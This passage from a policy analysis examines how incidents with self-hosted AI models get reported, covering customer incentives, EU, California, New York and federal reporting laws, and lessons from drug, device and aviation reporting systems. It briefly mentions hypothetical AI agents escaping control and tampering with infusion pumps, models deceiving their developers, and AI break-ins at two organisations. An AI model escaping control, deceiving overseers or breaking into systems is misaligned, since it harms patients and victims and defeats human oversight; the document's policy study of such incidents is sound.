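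Keeping a year of prompts may be the hardest term for customers to accept, because stored medical or legal text is a target for thieves and opposing lawyers. The customer could shorten the period, but the reviewer would then see less. A customer that kept no logs could truthfully say it knew of no incidents, even if some had occurred.

### When a customer would obey

A customer that cares only about money will report an incident if

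C < V + qP

where

- C is the cost of reporting, including staff time, legal advice and any approvals
- V is the value to the customer of the resulting fix
- q is the chance of exposure, meaning that the developer learns the customer knowingly kept quiet
- P is the penalty for having done so.

Suppose that reporting costs a hospital $100,000, the fix is worth $30,000 to it, and failing to report carries a 2% chance of being exposed and penalised $1 million. Reporting is then worth $30,000 + 0.02 × $1,000,000, or $50,000, to the hospital. Reporting costs twice that, so the hospital ignores its contractual duty despite the large penalty.

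The next table shows how far each figure would have to move, with the others unchanged, before the hospital reported.

| Figure | Now | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reporting | $100,000 | Below $50,000 |
| Value of the fix to the hospital | $30,000 | Above $80,000 |
| Chance of exposure | 2% | Above 7% |
| Penalty | $1 million | Above $3.5 million |
| Credit for reporting | None | Above $50,000 |

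Raising the penalty is probably the worst choice, even though it only means changing a number in the contract. Few hospitals would sign a contract with a $3.5 million penalty, and courts in many countries can refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to the developer's loss. A harsh penalty also gives managers a reason not to ask about incidents, since the duty covers only those the hospital learns of. The developer could instead threaten to withhold new versions of the model, but withholding them would leave patients with the faulty one.

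The yearly review can raise the chance of exposure much more, at least for faults that recur. Suppose the hospital's records contain 36,000 answers about medicines and the reviewer reads 1,000 of them, which would take about a working week at two minutes each. If staff knew of a fault that appeared 24 times during the year, the sample would have about a 49% chance of including at least one case. If the reviewer would recognise the fault and could tell that staff knew, the overall chance of exposure would rise from 2% to about 50%. A penalty of just over $140,000 would then be enough.

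If the mistake happened only once, the sample would have less than a 3% chance of including it. The total chance of exposure would be about 4.7%, and the hospital would still stay silent even if the penalty were $1 million. The reviewer could raise the chance of finding the mistake by starting from the hospital's accident records and complaints instead of sampling at random, but a hospital may be even less willing to let a reviewer see those.

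Making reports cheaper helps with both kinds of fault. A lawyer and a security officer could approve a standard form when the hospital signs the contract, rather than starting afresh after each incident. If this cut the cost to $60,000 and a modest review programme raised the chance of exposure to 4%, the right-hand side would be $70,000 and the hospital would report.

The developer's record of acting on reports also matters. The example assumes that a report brings the hospital $30,000 of benefit. If that is the value of receiving a fix, the hospital should multiply it by the chance of getting one. In the earlier invented figures for the air-gapped hospital, that chance was 16% within a year (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5), which reduces the expected benefit to $4,800. The chance of exposure would then have to exceed 9.5%. Customers whose earlier reports led to nothing will need a stronger incentive to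 send another.

These sums count only money, and organisations have other reasons not to report. They also leave out the benefit to everyone else who runs the model. If 50 other hospitals would each gain $30,000 from the same fix, the report would be worth $1.53 million to all 51 hospitals. The hospital that found the fault would pay the full $100,000 cost and receive about 2% of the benefit.

A credit is the most direct way to close this gap. At $60,000, it would make reporting worthwhile for the hospital without any audit or larger penalty, and the developer could spread the expense over all its customers' fees. Paying for reports might attract trivial or invented ones, so under the model clause the developer gives the credit only when the example reproduces the failure on its own copy of the model. A hospital might even look for faults to earn the credit, as security researchers do with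 software bugs.

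## Reporting duties in law

A law can require a hospital to report failures even if the hospital would refuse to sign a contract that did so. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require reports of AI incidents, but so far they have put most of the duties on developers, who usually cannot see what a model does on a customer's machines.

In an invented incident, a hospital buys a dosing assistant from a software vendor, which built it on a large developer's model. The hospital runs the assistant on its own servers. In December 2026, the assistant recommends ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner. A nurse gives the dose. The patient has a serious bleed but survives, and only the hospital knows what happened.

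| Reporting duty | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| EU: developers of the most capable models report serious incidents | Yes |
| EU: vendors of high-risk systems monitor them after sale | No, starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU: customers tell those vendors about serious incidents | No, same dates |
| California: developers report critical safety incidents (SB 53) | Yes |
| New York: developers report critical safety incidents (RAISE Act) | No, starts on 1 January 2027 |
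| US federal law: similar duties in the FRONTIER Act | No, still a bill |

### Europe's duty on model developers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to track and report serious incidents. These models can do many kinds of work and are capable enough to cause large-scale harm, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Publishing the weights does not exempt the developer. Developers must report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and in some cases to national authorities. Serious incidents include serious harm to even one person's health, such as the patient's bleed.

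The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone other parts, but not these rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

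Developers can meet the duty by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) or show compliance in another way. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

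The Code does require signatories to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also consider other methods, such as anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding bugs, and searches of software repositories and known malware. Similar sources revealed ChatBIT and the exposed Ollama servers, but they are unlikely to reveal a bleed in a single patient.

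The Code relies on signatories to invite reports from customers. Signatories must tell users, and companies that build on their models, about direct reporting channels, "if available". The hospital might never see such an invitation, because it dealt only with the vendor.

The Code has no separate incident rules for open-weight models. One method it suggests is privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs, which a developer can't do on somebody else's server. Under the Code, post-market monitoring ends when the model is no longer available on the market. If a developer took the weights off its website, its monitoring could end while thousands of copies kept running. The developer would still have to report any serious incident it heard about, because the reporting commitment covers the model's entire lifecycle.

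In the invented case, the developer has nothing to report in December 2026 because it hasn't heard about the bleed. If a newspaper covers the story in March 2027 and names the model, the developer then has 15 days to send the AI Office the dates, the harm and the chain of events "to the best of their knowledge", and must note what it does not yet know. Its final report should also explain which inputs led to the bad answer, but those are on the hospital's server.

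### Europe's later duties on vendors and hospitals

The AI Act creates a better reporting chain for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in hiring, education and credit decisions, and AI in some regulated products. Software sold to recommend doses would normally count as a medical device and probably also be high-risk.

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system, here the vendor, to collect data "actively and systematically" on how the system performs after sale. Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform first the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the authorities.

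Neither duty applied at the time of the bleed. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed both and took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The later date probably applies to the dosing assistant.

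If the same thing happened in September 2028, the hospital would have to tell the vendor at once, but the Act does not require the vendor to tell the model's developer. The vendor might fix its own product with an extra check on doses, while every other product built on the same model kept the fault.

The chain would be even shorter if the hospital had built the assistant itself from an open-weight model. The hospital would then be both provider and customer, so it would have no separate provider to inform. If the nurse had instead asked a general chatbot, the high-risk rules might not apply, because nobody had supplied the chatbot for medical use.

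Medical-device law fills part of the gap. A manufacturer in the EU must report serious incidents involving its devices to national authorities, and the AI Act leaves most incident reporting about medical devices to that law. If the assistant was a medical device, the vendor had to report the bleed in December 2026 once it knew about it, but only to the authorities.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both cover "frontier" models, which New York defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A model small enough to run on a hospital's own server may well fall below both that threshold and Europe's.

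The two states use similar definitions of a critical safety incident. New York's has four parts:

- unauthorised access to the weights, or changing or stealing them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without human oversight, or evading control. Bad medical advice is not one of these acts. The next table compares the laws on five events at the hospital, assuming the model is large enough for each law to cover. It includes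 the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July.

| Event | EU Code | California and New York | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist catches the wrong dose in time | No report | No report | No report |
| One patient has a serious bleed | Report within 15 days | No report | No report |
| The same fault harms 60 patients over a year | Report within 15 days, or ten if someone dies | No report | No report |
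| An AI agent escapes control, tampers with infusion pumps and injures a patient | Report within 15 days | Report | Report |
| A thief copies secret weights from the server and nobody is hurt | Report within five days | No report | Report |

California requires qualifying incidents to be reported to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the duty as applying to all frontier developers, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as applying to large developers. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, according to the wording reproduced by Counsel Stack,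 a legal database.

New York gives frontier developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert law enforcement or a public safety agency within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

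Neither state expressly requires developers to search customers' systems for incidents. But large developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify incidents, and New York can penalise a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. A developer that promised in its framework to search its hosted logs would have to do so, but the framework could leave out customers' own machines.

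Even an incident that qualifies can go unreported. In the infusion pump example, the hospital knows that the agent injured someone, but neither law requires it to tell the developer, which must report the injury but doesn't know about it.

When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, she acknowledged a version of this problem, stating that a report on a model modified by an outside party "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this as a way for developers to hedge about what was within their control. The allowance is fair to developers that know little about a modified model, though it doesn't help them learn more.

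In California, members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. A hospital engineer could therefore report a problem with the pumps without going through the developer, although the channel is not meant for ordinary failures like the wrong dose.

For those, American medical-device rules are more useful. If the assistant counts as a device, the hospital must report a serious injury to the assistant's manufacturer within ten working days, and a death to both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration. The vendor would then hear about the bleed, but the rules, like Europe's, do not require it to tell the company that trained the model.

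### Federal bills and executive orders

Congress had not replaced either state law by early December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would count any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and any loss of control, as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Developers would report to an Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The penalty could reach $1 million per violation per day. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours.

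LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July. On 19 November Trahan, one of its sponsors, released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. AI bills have generally moved slowly. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

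A Senate draft could matter more to California and New York, because it would override state AI laws while giving AI companies a duty of care (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If Congress passed such a law without its own reporting duty, the country could have fewer incident reports than it does now. New York has prepared for a less drastic change by letting its new office approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

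In December 2025 President Trump also issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two further directives from June 2026, an order on AI security and a national security memorandum. By August the White House had finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, under which agencies could get access to some models for up to 30 days. These tests would be unlikely to reveal a dosing mistake. The framework is voluntary and its reporting requirements are undisclosed, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026).

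### The same failure at a defence ministry

If the overdose happened at a European defence ministry's field hospital, neither the ministry nor its vendor would have to report it under the AI Act, even after August 2028, because the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the hospital also treated civilians, the use might not be exclusively military and the Act could apply.

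The developer's position is less clear. The exclusion refers to AI systems, and a developer that also sells its model commercially still has duties for the model. It arguably has to report a military accident that it hears about. But the ministry has no duty to tell the developer about an accident, and secrecy law could forbid anyone who knows the details from passing them on.

New York's law and the FRONTIER Act both exclude lawful activity of the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk, but the exclusion does not extend to loss of control. If an AI agent used by the Pentagon escaped control and injured a soldier, its developer might have to report the incident to New York. A developer with no more access than Anthropic has to Claude Gov would learn of the injury only if the Pentagon told it, and could not send classified details to a state office.

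### What law can add to contracts

Law can solve the problem of bargaining power. Few hospitals would sign a contract with a penalty large enough to make them report, but a legislature can impose one without their agreement. It can also give inspectors the right to see records, which would make it riskier for a hospital not to report.

The law can also require a hospital to report for the benefit of others that run the same model, even when reporting isn't worthwhile for the hospital itself. Governments often deal with this kind of problem by making everyone contribute, as when they require doctors to report infectious diseases.

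Reporting duties work best for organisations that a regulator already supervises. A health authority knows where its hospitals are and can ask each one which models it runs. It has no list of people who have downloaded a model at home, so a legal duty on them would be almost as hard to enforce as a licence term. One country's law also cannot make a foreign army report.

Even well-enforced laws may not get incident reports to the model's developer, because reports under the AI Act and the two state laws go to public authorities. From 2028 New York's office must publish findings based on anonymised and aggregated incident information, which could show a trend but would not give a developer the prompt it needs to reproduce a fault. The simplest improvement would be to require vendors to forward serious incidents to the developer, with an example based on an invented patient. Europe could add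 this requirement before its high-risk rules take effect. It would create no extra work for hospitals, which will have to tell the vendor anyway.

### Do these laws reward developers for not knowing?

If the law requires a developer to report only the incidents it knows about, the developer has a reason to learn about fewer of them. Suppose 20 reportable incidents a year happen on customers' machines, and each report costs the developer $200,000 in investigation and legal advice. A developer that gives customers a good way to report incidents might hear about 15 and spend $3 million, while one that never asks would spend nothing without breaking the law.

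Higher penalties would not fix this, because the developer that never asks has not failed to report anything it knows. They would mainly worry the careful developer, which has 15 deadlines to meet. The same incentive favours products that keep the developer from seeing the customer's data. Customers have good reasons to want those products, but the products also relieve the developer of reports it would otherwise have to make.

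Developers do have reasons to want to know about problems with their models. They can use the information to improve a product they sell, and a court hearing an injured patient's claim might ask what a careful company would have found out. These reasons are weaker for a free open-weight model, because the developer earns little from it and can't identify its users. The objection is therefore most serious for these models, whose use developers already see least.

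The law could require developers to monitor deployments. Europe's high-risk rules will do this for vendors, and the Code does it to a lesser extent for model developers. But a developer can't search a customer's air-gapped network, and a law forcing the customer to give it access would override the secrecy the customer wanted.

The duty to look for faults would be better placed on the customer, which has the records. But customers can also avoid learning about faults, by keeping no logs or never reading them. Europe's six-month rule will require the hospital to keep its logs but not to check a sample of them. If a pharmacist reviewed 200 randomly chosen dosing answers a month, which would take less than a working day at two minutes each, the hospital would have about an 87% chance of seeing a fault that affected 1% of all dosing answers. Once it had seen the fault, the hospital could no longer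 plead ignorance if it failed to report a patient's injury.

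## Why customers do not report incidents, and what confidential reporting can change

Before an incident on a customer's own machines can lead to improvements in a model, somebody has to notice that something went wrong, recognise the model's part in it, decide to report it, and reach a person who can act. Mandatory reporting puts pressure on people to report the problems they recognise, but it cannot make a nurse notice that a dose is wrong.

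### Noticing that something went wrong

Customers who run their own models have to do their own monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, catalogues the difficulties. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 participants from government, industry and universities, but does not measure how common each difficulty is.

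A self-hosting hospital can log every prompt and answer, have staff check a sample, and compare the model's advice with what later happened to the patient. But Rao and colleagues found that organisations often lack reliable correct answers to check a model against, because these arrive late, cost too much or never arrive. The hospital will learn that a patient bled, but it may never learn that the model's advice was bad if the patient recovered anyway.

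The records may also be scattered. A dosing assistant might leave one log on the model server, another in the vendor's application and a third in the patient's chart, and somebody has to match them up. A hospital on an air-gapped network can't use an online monitoring service, so it has to install and staff its own. Workshop participants complained about the cost of monitoring and the difficulty of hiring people who could do it. Asking users is cheaper, but one participant expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and only the unhappy ones to reply. Some staff also put work questions to AI services through their personal accounts, so even their employer has no record.

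### Recognising the model's part

In the hypothetical blood thinner overdose, the hospital's accident form might record a dosing error by nursing staff. That would be true, but an investigator who looked no further would retrain the nurse and leave the AI assistant unchanged.

Health professionals have the same trouble with drugs. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why they do not report side effects. In about a third of the studies, they thought it nearly impossible to be certain that a drug had caused a particular reaction.

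The hospital can send the same prompt to the same weights as often as it likes, whereas a doctor can't safely repeat a severe reaction. It should run the prompt many times, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. If the model makes the mistake in 3% of attempts, 100 attempts have about a 95% chance of reproducing it at least once. This works only if the hospital kept the prompt, the model's version and whatever the assistant had read from the patient's chart. Adding a box to the accident form for staff to record whether an AI system had given advice would at least remind them to save this information.

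### Deciding to tell

Once the hospital knows what happened, several people have reasons to keep quiet. The nurse may fear discipline. The hospital's lawyers may expect a written report to be used as evidence in the patient's claim, and its managers may fear bad publicity. A bank or an army may not be free to describe the work at all. Even a customer with nothing to fear gains little from reporting, because most of the benefit of a fix goes to other customers. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues of a "lack of incentives to report incidents".

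Fear of legal consequences may not be the main obstacle to reporting, at least for problems with drugs. Of the studies that García-Abeijon and colleagues reviewed, only 29% mentioned fear of a lawsuit, while 86% mentioned ignorance, such as not knowing what to report or how, and 85% mentioned lethargy, which includes lack of time. In the studies that mentioned each reason, an average of 20% of respondents cited legal fears, compared with 38% for ignorance and 33% for lethargy. A promise of immunity would leave the two most common obstacles in place. Training helps, but its effect fades, so hospitals have to repeat it.

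Fear of blame probably discourages reports of AI incidents more than reports of drug side effects. A doctor who prescribed the right drug has done nothing wrong if the patient reacts badly to it. An AI incident can be more like a tenfold overdose, after which people ask who should have caught the mistake.

### Reaching someone who can act

A nurse who wants to report the overdose could tell the IT department, the vendor, the model's developer or a health authority, and might well choose one that does nothing with the report. Experts are unsure too. One workshop participant asked where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and said it was "unclear still." In a third of the studies on side effects, health professionals could not get a reporting form when they needed one.

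### How much goes unreported in other fields

We have no good measure of how many AI incidents customers do not report. Drug side effects offer the best comparison, because researchers have counted the ones that official reporting schemes miss. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. For each study, it compared the number of side effects found through intensive data collection with the number reported to a scheme. The median share that went unreported was 94%. For more serious reactions, the median was 80% in general practice and 95% in hospitals.

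Reporting rates vary widely between studies. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4% had been reported to the national scheme. At one Australian centre, reports had been made for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Doctors are very unlikely to have missed such serious reactions in either group, so local habits must make a large difference.

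Severe harms seem somewhat more likely to be reported than mild ones. *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions*, a Chinese hospital study, found 160 reactions to cancer drugs through active monitoring and 50 through voluntary reports in the same period. Active monitoring found 95 mild reactions, compared with 15 from voluntary reports, but for severe reactions the counts were 20 and 15.

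Wrong answers from a model resemble drug side effects in that the harm is often slight, the cause is uncertain, and one product is used at thousands of sites. Doctors have had schemes for reporting side effects for decades and still seldom use them, so a new scheme for AI could easily do worse. Unlike a drug, however, a model produces written output, which the customer can search if it kept a record.

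Medical devices are harder to measure, because reports seldom come with reliable figures for how many devices are in use or how often they actually fail. *When signals diverge, what MAUDE can and cannot tell us* compares two kinds of implanted defibrillator, a device that shocks a failing heart back into rhythm. Trials and large registries found that the two gave needless shocks at similar rates. But in MAUDE, the American regulator's database of device reports, reports of needless shocks amounted to 3.5% of devices distributed for one kind and 0.2% for the other. This is probably partly because clinicians report problems they are unsure how to handle. People reporting AI incidents might similarly focus on strange behaviour and leave out routine omissions like the missed drug interaction. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* concludes that MAUDE, which also covers medical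 software, can't show how common any type of event is.

A rate for cyberattacks would be even harder to establish, because there is often no record like a patient's chart to check the reports against. Victims may not know that anything happened, like the two organisations that had not noticed Claude's break-ins until Anthropic told them. Cyberattacks are the closest match for incidents involving AI agents, and victims of both worry about admitting a weakness in public.

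### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

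The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted a system for sharing such warnings. It also punishes pilots who break its rules, and according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, it recognised that people would not trust a system it ran itself. It therefore asked NASA, the space agency, to run one. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe how it handles a report:

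1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anybody else sends NASA an account of something unsafe, online or by post.
2. Two analysts, who are experienced aviation professionals, screen it within five working days and look for urgent hazards.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter with questions.
4. NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved. It stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
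5. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation that can deal with it, such as an airport or the FAA. NASA has no power to order a repair.
6. NASA adds selected reports to a public database and destroys the originals. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*.

The receipt can spare the reporter a penalty. The FAA may not use the report as evidence. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold: the violation was inadvertent; it involved no crime, accident or evidence of incompetence; the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years; and the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot should have known about it.

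The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. If somebody reports one anyway, NASA forwards the report to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. For all other reports, the FAA states that confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management.

### What the aviation reports have achieved

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 246 reports. By then it had collected about 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts.

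Some alerts lead directly to fixes. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that crews might not see in bad weather. Another led an FAA office to arrange for charts that showed different directions for the same holding pattern to be corrected. NASA says the reports contributed considerably to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight.

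It is much harder to show how many lives the system has saved. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) credits it with contributing to a 95% fall in commercial aviation deaths over two decades, but aircraft, training and navigation all changed over the same period. NASA itself calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

The reports are also a poor guide to how often things go wrong. The FAA warns that nobody investigates most of them, that many similar events go unreported, and that people should not generally use the figures to determine trends. The number of reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and had almost recovered by 2023, so the drop is not evidence that flying became safer. The number of reports about an AI model would also rise and fall with use, publicity and customers' trust in the scheme. A developer could use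 the reports to decide what to investigate, but not to estimate how often its model fails.

### Why hospitals' own systems do worse

American hospitals also have incident reporting systems, but with weaker results. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) identified harm events among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, then checked what the hospitals had done about them. The findings are in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* and its companion, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

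Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* covers 266 events. Hospitals had definitely recorded 94 and missed about half, with the rest unclear. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. Official rules required the hospitals to report 15 of the 94 recorded events to outside bodies, but they reported only five, plus another seven voluntarily. Only 12 of the 266 events, or 4.5%, are therefore known to have been reported outside the hospital.

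The hospitals did little about the events they recorded. They had investigated 17 of the 48 that inspectors had enough information about, and changed something after 11. They still captured a larger share of harm events than the 14% reported in HHS OIG's earlier study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*.

Nobody knows what share of aviation incidents reaches NASA, so these figures can't prove that pilots report a larger share than hospital staff do. But the aviation system avoids some of the hospitals' problems. A pilot can report anything that seemed unsafe, without deciding whether it counts as harm, and gets something in return. The report also goes to specialists who look for somebody able to fix the problem. Confidentiality alone would not have led hospital staff to report events they did not regard as harm, and a customer's staff may likewise come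 to see a model's mistakes as normal.

### Does immunity shelter negligence?

A generous reporting scheme could let a hospital install a dosing assistant without testing it and avoid any penalty by reporting every mistake, and patients would have good reason to object to that.

The aviation rules address much of this objection. In the hospital example, they would protect the staff involved if a pharmacist caught the wrong dose in time, but not if the patient bled, because that would be an accident. They would not protect anyone who had deliberately ignored a warning. The FAA's waiver also covers only the FAA's own penalties, so an injured person could still sue. Lawmakers can also offer leniency while keeping reporting compulsory. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that the EU's aviation law, Regulation 376/2014, combines a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of the reporter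 and compulsory removal of identities, and suggests a similar approach for incident reports under the AI Act.

Regulators who grant immunity can't punish the near misses that are reported, but they would never have heard about most of them otherwise. Suppose that, without a reporting scheme, a health authority would discover two of a region's 100 near misses in a year. If immunity brings in reports of 20, the authority loses at most two penalties and learns about many more faults. Immunity looks much less worthwhile if the scheme brings in only the two that the authority would have discovered anyway.

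The reply is weaker for organisations than for individuals. The FAA's waiver protects a pilot's licence, and a hospital could similarly protect a nurse from discipline. But a hospital that reports the same fault every month is choosing to keep the assistant running, and it should lose its protection if it does not act on the first report. An AI scheme would also need separate promises from the regulator, the nurse's employer and the developer that wrote the contract, since each could impose its own penalty.

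### AI reporting schemes and proposals

Public databases of AI incidents offer no such bargain. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared two of them, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, which held 905 and 657 incidents in May 2024. Anyone can submit an incident to either, but neither gives people an incentive to do so. The AI Incident Database collects events that have appeared in the news, so it will rarely include a single bleed on a ward.

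*FLARE-AI* (2026), an audit of reporting forms, also covers two more specialised channels. MITRE ATLAS takes reports of attacks on any vendor's AI systems. Mozilla's 0DIN runs a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, and puts them in touch with the affected vendor. This helps them reach someone who can act, but it suits a security researcher who can reproduce a flaw better than a nurse who wants to report a worrying incident.

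Several recent proposals borrow from aviation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the ASRS as an example of how confidentiality can encourage reporting. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* proposes a global database of AI incidents in finance. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses separating reports from liability, and separating operators, regulators and investigators from one another. It warns that without these separations, operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. NASA already runs a similar system for American railways, and NASA (2021) has presented this approach to people working in cybersecurity.

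Detail makes incident reports more useful to developers but can compromise privacy. To protect privacy, *Beyond Predictable Paths* proposes that standard reports use broad categories instead of free text, with enough reports in each category that none stands out. But a developer can't reproduce a mistake from the words "wrong dosage advice", and the FAA considers pilots' own accounts a rich source for understanding hazards. The paper suggests varying the detail according to whether a report is for the public, for reproducing the fault or for a court. For example, the public could see the category, while the developer received a test question about an invented patient.

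### A cleared intermediary for classified users

The military pharmacist could not use a NASA-style website because the facts must stay on an approved network. A government could instead put a small reporting office on that network, separate from the units that use the model and the officials who buy it.

Analysts with security clearances would receive the pharmacist's report there, ask questions and remove the names. They would run the prompt on their own copy of the model to confirm the mistake, then invent a question that triggered it too. They would have to do this before destroying the original report, because afterwards nobody could ask the reporter for details. An official would check a short standard form giving the model's version, the invented question and how often the model got it wrong, and release it to the developer. The office could send a fuller warning to other cleared sites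 that use the model without waiting for a fix.

This would have some advantages over relying on the vendor's engineers. The analysts would not need to keep the customer happy, and one office could serve sites that no engineer visits. It could also combine reports from several agencies, so that the developer would not learn which one had the problem. Reports of unlawful use would go to an inspector general or a prosecutor, just as NASA passes on reports of crimes.

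Removing names would do little to protect someone who reports from the only unit that uses the model for a certain task. Commanders might also discourage reports that embarrassed them, so the office would need the power to protect individuals from punishment. An invented question might not reproduce some faults, such as one caused by the hospital's own records system. The analysts would then have to describe the fault in words and get that description approved.

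### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

Since reports can't show how often something happens, a scheme needs a second source. The method that uses marked fish to estimate the number in a lake also works for incidents. Suppose that customers report 40 incidents in a year, and an independent audit of the same customers' records finds 50, of which 10 are also among the 40. The audit has found a quarter of the reported incidents, so its 50 should be about a quarter of the total, N:

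N ≈ (reported × found by audit) ÷ on both lists = (40 × 50) ÷ 10 = 200

| | Audit found | Audit missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Not reported | 40 | 120 (estimated) | 160 (estimated) |
| Total | 50 | 150 (estimated) | 200 (estimated) |

The two lists together contain 80 different incidents, so about 120 of the estimated 200 are on neither list. Customers reported 10 of the 50 incidents that the audit found, which suggests that 80% go unreported. Hazell and Shakir's figures for drugs come from the same kind of comparison. The estimate of 200 is rough because only 10 incidents are on both lists, and a standard formula gives a 95% range of about 110 to 270 for the total.

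The calculation assumes that:

- both lists cover the same customers, period and definition of an incident
- the auditors can tell when two records describe the same incident
- every entry is a real incident
- being on one list does not make an incident more or less likely to be on the other
- incidents do not differ in ways that affect their chances of appearing on both lists.

The last assumption usually fails, because serious incidents are easier to report and to find. Suppose that 10 of the reported incidents and 12 of the audited ones were serious, with six on both lists. The formula then gives 20 serious incidents (10 × 12 ÷ 6) and 285 minor ones (30 × 38 ÷ 4). The total rises from 200 to 305, so auditors should estimate serious and minor incidents separately when they have enough cases.

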